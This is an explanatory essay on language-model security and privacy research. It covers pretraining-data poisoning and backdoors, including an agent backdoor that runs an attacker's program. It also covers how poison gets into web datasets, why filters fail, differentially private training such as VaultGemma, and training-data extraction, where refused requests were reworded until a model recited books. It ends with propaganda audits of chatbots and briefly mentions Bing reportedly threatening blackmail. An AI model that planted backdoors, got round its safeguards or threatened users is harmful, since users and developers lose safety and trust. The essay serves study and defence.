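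Daniel Alber and colleagues found a similar result to Zhang's with medical misinformation. They reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical claims made it more likely to give harmful answers. In one test, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. About 2,000 false articles on vaccines, a million tokens in all, raised its rate of harmful output by nearly 5%. The effect was modest, but the model did as well as a clean one on standard medical benchmarks, so a hospital relying on those benchmarks would not have noticed it.

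The most worrying result concerns agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer instead of only writing text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that makes an agent run a program of the attacker's choosing on the user's machine. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, again poisoning 0.1% of the data, about 500,000 documents. All the later training was clean and included practice on computer tasks. They counted an attack as successful if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

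The attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest when the trigger could occur naturally in a user's request. It succeeded on 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. Clean models never issued the command.

Hu and colleagues also tried less poison, using only the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. The attack succeeded on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 poisoned documents (0.0005%) and on 0.8% with about 50,000. They trained one model for each amount and attribute the lower success rate with more poison to chance. Even a 1.4% success rate may be dangerous if many people use the agent. But the comparison suggests that the figure of 250 documents applies to backdoors that produce gibberish, and that a complicated behaviour which has to survive later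 training needs far more. We can't tell from this experiment whether the attack needs a certain number of poisoned documents or a certain share of the training data, because the researchers never varied the size of the dataset.

These experiments also gave conflicting results on whether larger models are easier to poison. Larger agents were more vulnerable, planted preferences faded more in larger models after fine-tuning, and the gibberish attack worked equally well at all sizes. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which a model with 72 billion parameters learned backdoors much more easily than one with 1.5 billion. That study poisoned models after pretraining. The largest model in the pretraining experiments described here had 13 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K2's size.

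### How poison could reach a training set

All of these researchers put the poison into the data themselves, whereas a real attacker has to get it past a developer. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes two ways of doing so. Many datasets are lists of web addresses, so someone who gains control of an address can change what later users download. Others contain periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia, so a false edit that is online when the copy is made stays in the copy, even if a volunteer corrects the site minutes later. The researchers examined 10 popular datasets and knew of no real attack of this kind at the time. According to Zhang and colleagues, they estimated that an attacker could alter at least 6.5% of English Wikipedia. That would have been about 0.27% of the training data for OLMo, an open model, more than the 0.1% used in most of the experiments.

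Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that a comment posted on an ordinary web page would end up in training data. They inserted false comments into stored copies of pages to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of pages had a comment section, 71.9% of the comments survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters used for a recent version of OLMo. Multiplying these rates gives a chance of about 0.13%, so an attacker who tried pages at random would need to attempt about 190,000 to get 250 through.

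The researchers consider this feasible with automated posting. But their comments averaged 38 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain only a few per cent of the poison in 250 of those documents, and might not be enough.

### Defences

The filters in that simulation removed 94.5% of the pages with false comments, but they also removed 92.8% of such pages when the original comments were left in place. They were discarding pages with comments in general rather than detecting poison.

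A filter that did recognize poison would force an attacker to publish more documents, but it might not stop her. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly discards 1% of clean ones. The developer loses very little data, and an attacker who needs 250 documents to get through must publish 2,500. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter would have to catch nearly all poisoned documents to make the attack impractical.

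Existing detectors are far from reliable, at least in fine-tuning. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests three programs that look for unusual text in a dataset with about 2% poison. In most configurations, they found none of it. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) covers six ways of cleaning a dataset, including a control that randomly removes 10% of the samples. Some versions used exact knowledge of the attack and its target, but the paper still concludes that poisoning can survive such defences.

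A filter can also fail because the text it is meant to remove isn't in the training data. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, including El-Mhamdi, taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the training data. They used other text, chosen by an optimization program, that made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. The models lost no accuracy on benchmarks. They present the method as a way for the owner of a dataset to prove that someone trained a model on it.

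In Graf's tests, having a model rewrite web text before training removed gibberish and other unnatural poison, but about two-thirds of the false claims remained. A rewrite that preserves a text's meaning would tend to preserve its false claims too.

Knowing where data comes from would help more directly. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* recommends integrity checks, which reveal whether a file has changed since someone compiled the dataset. The researchers supplied code for these checks to the most popular download tool. For sites such as Wikipedia, the paper recommends copying pages in random order, or waiting long enough for moderators to undo bad edits. These measures barely reduce accuracy, but they can't help if a page was already false when it was first collected. Graf and colleagues suggest, but did not test, removing comments before training or giving less weight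 to pages where anyone can post.

In tests by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened the German-language backdoor. The rate depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training data. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell when the backdoor is gone.

The remaining option is to check what the model does. Alber and colleagues compared a model's medical statements with a database of established relations between drugs, diseases and treatments. This caught 92% of the harmful passages, though their figures imply that about one in five of the passages it flagged was harmless. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what the agent may do and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures can stop a malicious command whatever the trigger is, without affecting the model's accuracy, but they make the agent slower and less convenient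 to use, and they don't prevent a chatbot from subtly favouring one company.

### The bound on targeted poisoning

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proved the theorem on targeted attacks that El-Mhamdi and colleagues cited in the first version of their paper. The theorem concerns a model that chooses between two labels. The attacker sees the training data and the question the model must answer, then replaces a share η of the examples. If some rule in the class being learned fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is of order *d*η, where *d* is the model's VC dimension.

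To see where *d* comes from, suppose 90% of the data concerns one common question, and the rest is divided equally among 1,000 rare questions with unrelated answers. Each rare question then accounts for one example in 10,000. An attacker who can replace one example in 10,000 can do little to the common question, but she can replace all the data on any one rare question. Rare questions come up 10% of the time, which is 1,000 × 1/10,000, or *d*η. The model can only guess at them and gets about half wrong, or about 5% of all questions.

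The theorem is more encouraging than the EPFL paper suggests. Hanneke and colleagues also construct a method whose error is at most a constant times *d*η, so if *d*η is tiny, a targeted attack will usually fail against that method. But they ignore computing time, and nobody trains language models with this method.

Language doesn't satisfy the theorem's main condition, because people complete the same sentence differently and no model can fit them all. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that in this case even the best learning method lets an attacker add an error of order √(*d*η), ignoring logarithmic factors. If *d*η is 0.01, the added error is about 10%, compared with about 1% when the condition holds. To achieve this, the method has to make random choices, because an attacker can make a deterministic method err almost every time.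 Disagreement among honest users therefore makes targeted attacks much more effective, as the EPFL group argued for averages.

The bound seems at first to explain the 250 documents. It says that an attacker needs on the order of |*D*|/*d* false examples, where |*D*| is the size of the dataset. If *d* is the number of parameters and each token counts as an example, this ratio is 20 for any model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The bound would then predict that the number of false examples needed is the same for models of every size.

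The other runs don't fit this explanation. Going from half to double the usual amount of text multiplies the ratio by four, yet the attack worked about equally well. In the fine-tuning test, Souly and colleagues kept the model fixed and used up to 100 times as much clean data, which also had little effect on the attack. The 100 documents that failed contained about 168,000 tokens, so the experiments don't support the EPFL inference that a handful of false data points, or even one, could be enough.

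This doesn't refute the theorem, which concerns the best possible attack on the worst possible distribution of data. It also measures something different, since in a backdoor attack the attacker changes the question too, by adding a trigger that ordinary questions never contain. A model with a backdoor could therefore answer every ordinary question correctly and have no error by the theorem's standard. In both the theorem and the experiments, an attacker gains most by concentrating on something about which there is little honest data.

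### A trade-off or a missing defence

The EPFL paper claims that making a model more secure makes it less accurate. In one version of this claim, a smaller model would be safer but less accurate. The evidence for this is mixed. A smaller model gave some protection against the agent backdoor but none against gibberish, and the smallest models kept the most bias towards the attacker's preferred company after fine-tuning.

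Poisoned models are usually as accurate as clean ones. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean model scored 58.3%. Accuracy tests therefore won't reveal the attack, but these scores don't show how much accuracy a defence would sacrifice. To measure that, researchers would have to train one model with a defence and one without, attack both, and compare their accuracy and resistance. None of the pretraining experiments described here does this. They show that poisoning can take few resources and that the defences tested so far are weak. These results are compatible with an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy and resistance, but also with the existence of a good defence that nobody has found yet.

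## Experiments that train with privacy protection

Privacy researchers have trained language models with a defence and compared them with models trained without one, which the poisoning experiments did not do. Almost all of these researchers use differentially private gradient descent, which Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016. The main test case is VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that Google released in September 2025. It was then the largest open model trained this way from scratch.

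### Private gradient descent

Private gradient descent limits how much any one example can contribute to a training step and then adds noise. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the four examples in a batch have gradients (3, 4), (0.3, 0.4), (0, −2) and (0.6, 0).

1. Clip each gradient. The developer chooses a maximum length, here 1, and the program shortens any longer gradient to that length. (3, 4) has length 5, so it becomes (0.6, 0.8), and (0, −2) becomes (0, −1). The other two are short enough already.
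2. Average them. The result is (0.375, 0.05).
3. Add noise. One example can change the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, so the program adds noise of about that size to the sum. For the average of four gradients, this means a standard deviation of 0.25 per parameter. If the noise happens to be (0.1, −0.2), the model moves by (0.475, −0.15), and its second parameter goes the wrong way.
4. Count the privacy spent. An accounting program calculates ε for a chosen δ from the amount of noise, the chance that a given example lands in a batch, and the number of steps.

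With 4,000 examples in the same proportions, the average would be the same but the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.00025. Large batches are therefore the main way to make private training accurate. But they also use each example more often, which weakens the privacy guarantee faster unless the dataset grows too.

Clipping slows training because it requires a separate gradient for every example, whereas ordinary training needs only the gradient of the whole batch. In tests reported in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), this made training a 3-billion-parameter model six times slower.

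### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma on the same data as Gemma 2, an earlier model trained without privacy protection. The data consisted of 13 trillion tokens, mostly English, from web documents, code and scientific articles. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* that the model satisfies differential privacy with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each of its 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens.

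The batches had to be that large because of the number of parameters. If the clipping length is set to 1, the noise added to the sum of the gradients has a standard deviation of 0.61 per parameter, which gives a noise vector about 19,400 long over a billion parameters. The sum of 518,000 clipped gradients can be at most 518,000 long, and is usually much shorter because the gradients partly cancel. With a batch of 1,000, the same noise would have been 19 times as long as the longest possible sum. The √*d* in the theory of private averages therefore also appears in practice, and Google compensated for it with more data per step.

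The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests for this model, an ordinary Gemma model of the same size, and GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
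| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training is now about as accurate as ordinary training was five years earlier. This is a fair summary overall, although VaultGemma scores nine points below GPT-2 on HellaSwag.

The comparison with Gemma 3 gives a distorted picture of how much performance is lost to privacy protection. Gemma 3 has a newer design and training recipe, which exaggerates the loss. But comparing models of equal size also hides much of the loss, because it ignores the computation used in training. VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters. A company that used its chips for private training would give up that larger model,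 which would be far better than Gemma 3 1B.

### One sequence, not one person

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to each sequence of 1,024 tokens. In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model will respond much as if it had never seen it, but that it can generally supply a fact found in many sequences. They add that protecting whole users would be better where developers know which data belongs to whom.

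The difference is large for anyone who writes a lot. The million or so words a person types in a decade fill roughly 1,300 sequences. By the simple rule for groups of records, an ε of 2 per sequence allows an ε of 2,600 for that person, which is no protection. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Google's sampling could put the same document into the training data up to seven times, and seven copies of a sequence have a combined ε of 14.

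Even for single sequences, δ is larger than is usually recommended. Thirteen trillion tokens make about 12.7 billion sequences, and δ should be far less than one divided by that number, but it is slightly more. Google could have stated a smaller δ for the same model, but only with a larger ε.

Google also tested whether VaultGemma could reproduce its training data. The researchers took about a million samples, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when they allowed small differences. Every ordinary Gemma model they tested reproduced some of its training text.

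In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi repeated the test with text that VaultGemma was more likely to have memorized. They argue that a random sample consists mostly of text that occurs once, which models rarely memorize, so they used about 14,500 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

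These results are consistent with Google's, because the guarantee applies to each copy of a passage separately. Diwan and colleagues could not see VaultGemma's training data, so they can't be sure that it contained every passage. Some completions might also be good guesses. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (2026) argues that a differential privacy guarantee alone cannot reliably control what people can extract when the text is predictable. But guessing can't explain every completion. In one case, VaultGemma received half of a cryptographic hash, which looks like a random string of letters and digits, and supplied the other half.

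Diwan and colleagues also gave the model 200 prompts such as "Email address of" followed by a common first name. Two answers contained details that matched real people. They acknowledge that this is weak evidence because they can't tell whether the details came from the training data.

### Rare facts

VaultGemma's scores fit the theory that accuracy on rare cases requires memorization. The model scores only three points below Gemma 3 on everyday social situations, which many texts describe, but 29 points below it on general knowledge, where a fact may appear in only a few texts.

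Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that a privately trained model can make false claims about what it failed to learn, rather than just leaving it out. They asked models to write Wikipedia articles, split the results into separate claims and used a program to check each claim against the real article. On topics in artificial intelligence, 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 1B and 28% for GPT-2. On scientific topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%), which is older than the articles, while Gemma 3 scored 50%. The program often disagreed with human judges about individual claims, but a smaller human check of privately fine-tuned models also found that privacy led to more errors.

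Ramesh and colleagues think the noise flattens the model's predictions. A model that has learned a fact gives nearly all the probability to the right word. One trained with noise spreads the probability over more words and may pick a wrong one.

They also tested how often a fact must appear in the data for a model to learn it with privacy protection. They made up facts about the capitals of fictional places and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At an ε of 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at an ε of 13 or less it learned none. But the facts came to only 580 sentences per pass, so private training had very little data to outweigh the noise. VaultGemma still learned a good deal at a stricter ε because it was trained on billions of sequences.

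### Protecting everything a person wrote

To protect all of a user's data, a developer can combine the gradients from that user's examples into one and clip it. In 2024, Zachary Charles and colleagues compared this method with clipping each example's gradient separately and adding enough noise to cover all the examples one person may contribute. Clipping per user was usually better when the privacy requirement was strict or the developer had plenty of computing power. They fine-tuned models with hundreds of millions of parameters on data from hundreds of thousands of users, but the models had already learned the language from text without this protection.

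Phone keyboards are the best example of user-level privacy in a product. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe them as a tempting source of training text and as a place where parents may write sensitive things about their child. Google uses federated learning to train the models that suggest the next word in its keyboard, Gboard. In 2024, it reported that it had released more than 30 such models with user-level privacy guarantees, with ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and a δ of 10⁻¹⁰.

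At the lower end, the protection is strong. If only one parent typed a secret about the child, the guarantee covers that secret too, and if both did, the combined ε is still about 2. At the upper end, ε is close to the 14 that critics called unreasonable in Apple's iOS 10, so the guarantee is weak.

Gboard doesn't refute the EPFL argument, however, because its models have only a few million parameters. A widely spoken language has more phone users than that, so the models come close to meeting the EPFL condition that parameters be far fewer than users. They also only have to suggest a word, which is much easier than holding a conversation.

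### Private training on top of public text

Optimists have a good case that the loss of accuracy will shrink. Large batches reduce the noise, and a model that has already learned the language from public text has much less left to learn from private data. In the film-review experiment by Li and colleagues, private fine-tuning lowered accuracy by only two percentage points. Companies also have a use for private fine-tuning, since many want to adapt a model to their own records. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) presented the software behind VaultGemma as a tool for this purpose.

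Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini raised three objections to this approach in 2022:

- Text on the public web can still be private. Someone may have posted it about another person, or posted it for a small audience and never expected a company to train on it. Calling a model "private" when only its fine-tuning was private could mislead people and discredit differential privacy.
- The usual tests may exaggerate how well the approach works, because the supposedly private data in them resembles the public data. Hospital records, for instance, may have little in common with anything on the web.
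- The approach works best with models too large to run on a phone or laptop. People would therefore have to send their data to a company in order to use them, which could leave them with less privacy overall.

The first objection matches the one El-Mhamdi and colleagues raised against private fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues at Google agree that private fine-tuning can create "a false sense of security", so they trained VaultGemma privately from the start.

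Some evidence now supports the second objection. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including some about products that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. The privacy protection applied to each sequence of 512 tokens. On the articles about artificial intelligence, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of correct claims from 32.9% to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning with an ε of 16 raised it to only 33.8%, about a fifth of that gain. With an ε of 8, the share was 31.6%, slightly lower than before fine-tuning. These differences are small, and some could be due to chance. But private fine-tuning did not damage what GPT-J already knew, so it seems to work much better for bringing out existing knowledge than for adding new facts.

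Teaching a model which answers people prefer is also hard to do privately. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, a 3-billion-parameter model given standard private training with an ε of 16 picked the preferred answer 55% of the time, compared with 64% after ordinary training and 50% for random guessing. This is a serious problem for chatbots, because people's conversations and ratings are among the most sensitive data that developers use. Success on film reviews clearly doesn't carry over to every task, though researchers may well find better methods than the standard one.

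### Apertus and protection without a guarantee

A developer can also reduce leaks without a formal guarantee. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of open language models that researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre built with others. The larger of the two main models has 70 billion parameters, 70 times as many as VaultGemma, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

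The Apertus team took three main precautions. They left out pages from websites that had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owner objected. They filtered out personal data such as email addresses and phone numbers. They also used a modified training objective called the goldfish loss, which makes it harder for a model to reproduce its training text verbatim.

The goldfish loss skips some tokens when it calculates how well the model predicts the text, so the model isn't trained to predict them. The tokens just before a given token determine whether the loss skips it, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. When the model later starts to reproduce the passage, it will often choose a different token at a gap and diverge from the original. The Apertus team reports that this strongly reduced verbatim recall while the model kept its performance on benchmarks.

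That is a much smaller drawback than VaultGemma's, in a much larger model, but the protection is also weaker. Only a website's owner can opt out, so a person who posts on a forum has no say. A filter can recognize a phone number by its format, but a sentence about a neighbour's illness has no special format. If a copy of a passage is worded slightly differently, the goldfish loss can leave gaps in different places, so the model may still learn the whole passage. The model can also learn a secret and repeat it in other words. These measures make accidental recitation less likely, but they set no limit on what a determined attacker could find out.

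### How far the price can fall

Google planned VaultGemma with scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training. For *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), McKenna, Huang and colleagues trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They found they could predict the loss from the model's size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. An accounting program can calculate that ratio without training a model, so they could estimate the loss for many combinations of ε, data and computing power. After Google refined the method, the prediction for VaultGemma was within 1% of the actual loss.

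Under these laws, private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones and be trained on far more text. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best ordinary model would have about 10 billion parameters and the best private one about 100 million. For an ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter. Choosing the configuration well can save between 80% and 99% of the computation, so part of the disadvantage of private training was due to bad planning, and that disadvantage has already shrunk.

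Beyond a certain point, extra computing power hardly improves a model trained with privacy protection unless the developer also collects more data or accepts a larger ε. If 100 million people each contribute one sequence and ε is 1, improvement stops at about 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. McKenna and colleagues suggest that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

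In both examples, the model has about as many parameters as there are people in its training data. The EPFL condition is similar but stricter. If the pattern held for much larger models, a model with a trillion parameters would need data from a trillion people, over a hundred times the world's population. If each sequence counted as a separate record, as it did for VaultGemma, the developer would need about 10¹⁵ tokens, close to what El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate a billion people type in a decade.

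This is the best experimental support for the EPFL view of privacy, but it does not prove impossibility. The extrapolation extends to models more than a thousand times larger than the largest one tested. The laws also describe only one training method, whereas a lower bound would have to cover every method. And they concern the size at which a private model stops improving, which may be large enough for many purposes. Gemma 3 1B performs far better than GPT-2 with fewer parameters, so researchers can evidently improve models without making them larger, and some of those improvements should carry over to private training.

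Private models will therefore probably keep improving but remain well behind the best ordinary ones. This supports the weaker EPFL claim, that developers can't have both the highest accuracy and strong privacy, more than the claim that large models are bound to be dangerous. Nobody has yet measured how much accuracy a large chatbot would lose under the guarantee that the EPFL theorem concerns, which would protect everything a person wrote, starting from the first step of training. To provide that guarantee, developers would need to know who wrote each page, and text from the web rarely comes with that information.

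## What deployed models have leaked and absorbed

The chatbots that most people use have no formal guarantee of privacy or of resistance to poisoning. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argued that such models "must be regarded as a major danger to our societies". Two of their worries were that a model will reveal text it has memorized and that propagandists can get it to repeat false claims. Researchers have since tested both on models in public use.

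### The scenarios in the paper

El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe how a phone keyboard that helps to train a central model could leak text that the writer thinks only the recipient can see, because the keyboard reads each message before WhatsApp or Signal encrypts it. They add that strict differential privacy, with an ε far below 1, would make such a model too inaccurate to be useful. Google's Gboard models don't settle whether this is true, because even their strictest ε is close to 1.

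Chatbots can also influence the people who talk to them. Microsoft's Xiaoice reportedly had 660 million users in China and went offline there after reportedly writing that it dreamed of travelling to the United States. In 2023 Microsoft's new Bing reportedly threatened to blackmail a user. In these cases the developer had lost control of what the model wrote, which is a different problem from the two the theorems cover.

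El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite an estimate that 70% of views on YouTube come from its recommendations. If only 1% of these concern vaccines, climate change or mental health, they calculate, YouTube makes tens of millions of "potentially life-endangering recommendations" a day. But the 1% is an assumption, and the total includes recommendations of accurate videos on these subjects. More interestingly, they argue that disinformation campaigns have more money than people who provide reliable public information, so the campaigns publish more, and a model trained on the web may learn more from them.

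Most of the evidence concerns chatbots, because anyone can question one, whereas outsiders can't easily see what a platform recommends to two billion people.

### Books and personal data

The first large leak from a popular chatbot came in 2023. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker could extract gigabytes of training text from language models, including several whose parameters were public. ChatGPT was harder to extract text from because OpenAI had trained it to behave as a helpful assistant, so it rarely recited training text in normal conversation. The researchers found a kind of request that made it stop acting like a chatbot and produce training text 150 times as often. For about $200, and without knowing beforehand what was in the training data, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages,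 some with people's email addresses and phone numbers.

Nasr and colleagues had warned OpenAI before they published, and ChatGPT later began to reject the kind of request they had used. This blocked one way to extract the memorized text but did not remove the text from the model. The researchers concluded that training a language model to be a well-behaved assistant does not eliminate memorization.

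Models from 2025 leaked much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and asked them to continue. Two models complied at once. The other two refused, so the researchers sent reworded versions of the request until one worked. They then kept asking for more and compared the output with the book, counting only long passages that matched almost word for word. The most successful runs for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* went as follows.

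| Model | Share of the book recovered | Reworded requests before one worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | none needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | none needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

They tried to extract eleven books still in copyright, mostly ones that an open model was known to have memorized, but usually recovered 10% or less. They did recover nearly all of two of these books and two older ones from Claude. They warn against using the figures to rank the models, because they used different settings for each model.

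The figure for GPT-4.1 is particularly easy to misread because the model refused to continue after the first chapter, so nobody knows how much more of the book it had memorized. A low score can mean that a model memorized little, that its safeguards worked, or that the attackers gave up too soon.

Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Anthropic no longer offered Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its chat interface, though the researchers don't claim this was a response to their work. When their 90-day waiting period ended in December, the method still worked on some of the systems.

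Extracting a bestseller from a model is weak evidence that someone could extract a private email. Models memorize repeated text much more readily, and a bestseller's text appears in many places on the web, while an email may appear once. The attacker also has to supply the opening words, which she won't have for an email she has never seen. The 2023 attack on ChatGPT is closer to what the EPFL group feared, since it didn't require those words and revealed personal details.

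Neither leak proves that an accurate model has to leak. The goldfish loss made Apertus recite less training text with little loss of performance, so commercial models may recite some of theirs because their developers didn't take similar precautions. A better test for privacy would be to plant invented personal details in the training text, once each, and see how many of them outsiders could recover from the finished chatbot.

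### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to feed propaganda to chatbots involves a group of websites called the Pravda network. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, identified the network in February 2024. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes about 150 sites that repost material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the sites publish 3.6 million articles a year. Yet one of the English-language sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The nonprofit inferred that the articles were probably meant for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (LLM means large language model).

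NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the false claim, 48.2% debunked it and 18.2% did neither.

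NewsGuard blamed the Pravda network for these results, but its own figures make the cause less clear. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to a false Pravda story, so at least 95 of the answers that repeated a claim had no such link. Some answers that cited the network debunked the claim. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, which could account for many of the missing links. But a chatbot could also have found the claim at its original source, since the network reposts what others have written, or accepted what the question assumed. NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi told the German broadcaster DW that neutral questions also produced false answers, though less often than requests meant to produce misinformation.

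Academic researchers soon challenged the audit. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions, several times each, from Manchester and Bern, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers (8%) cited a Pravda site, and just four of these used the citation to support a false claim. Nearly all the citations came in reply to narrow questions that closely matched stories on Pravda sites. The researchers attribute the citations to "data voids", subjects on which a search finds little reliable material.

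Alyukov and colleagues also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it. NewsGuard's scoring rules partly address the last criticism. NewsGuard counted an answer as a debunk if it called the claim misinformation, and as misinformation if it repeated the claim with only a word of caution.

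Their explanation of the citations is convincing, but they go too far when they treat it as evidence against grooming. They reason that successful grooming would affect all kinds of questions, whereas theory and experiments on poisoning suggest that an attacker has the most influence where there is little honest text. A propagandist who understood this would look for data voids, or create one by inventing a story that no reliable outlet has covered. An article in Riddle likewise argues that the two audits don't contradict each other, and *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites research suggesting that hostile states may be deliberately targeting data voids.

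It is hard to infer a campaign's intentions from a chatbot's answers. Alyukov and colleagues point out that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so a network with millions of articles and hardly any readers might exist mainly to impress its funders.

### Audits in 2026

Later audits also found that chatbots usually reject propaganda but sometimes repeat it. The German broadcaster NDR studied the German-language Pravda site, which had published over 800,000 articles in three years. Chatbots cited the Pravda network in two of NDR's 30 queries, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

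The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a different Russian source, a fake human rights group that the EU and the US have sanctioned. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims. Another 16.6% endorsed them, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, and 30.9% discussed the subject without warning the reader about the source. OpenAI replied that its model in the test had been available only to developers and had since been retired. This is a reasonable objection to drawing conclusions about ChatGPT, but developers build public products on such models.

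In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard made a more useful comparison by putting 30 questions based on recent Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). The chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They failed less often than the search engines. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many supposed failures gave useful context.

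NPR asked its questions in English, but an audit by the research group Policy Genome found that the language of a question affects how likely the answer is to contain disinformation (Euronews, 2026). Centrum.cz reports that Alice, the chatbot of the Russian company Yandex, supported Kremlin propaganda in 86% of its answers in Russian.

These audits can't show whether chatbots are improving, because each used different claims, models and scoring rules. The auditors also picked questions likely to make the chatbots fail, so the failure rates don't measure how often an ordinary user sees propaganda.

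### Search results or training data

The theorems on poisoning concern text that changes a model's parameters during training. A chatbot that searches the web bases its answer on a few pages, but its parameters stay the same. The developer can end a bad page's influence at once by blocking it, whereas text the model was trained on can affect its answers for as long as the model is in use.

Dates help show whether a chatbot absorbed a falsehood in training or found it by searching. One chatbot in NewsGuard's audit cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, and NewsGuard published its results early in March. No company could have trained a model on that article and released it in two weeks, so the chatbot must have found it by searching. The falsehoods NPR tested first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so its August test probably also depended mostly on search and on how well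 the models evaluated what they found. Neither test provides much evidence about poisoned training data.

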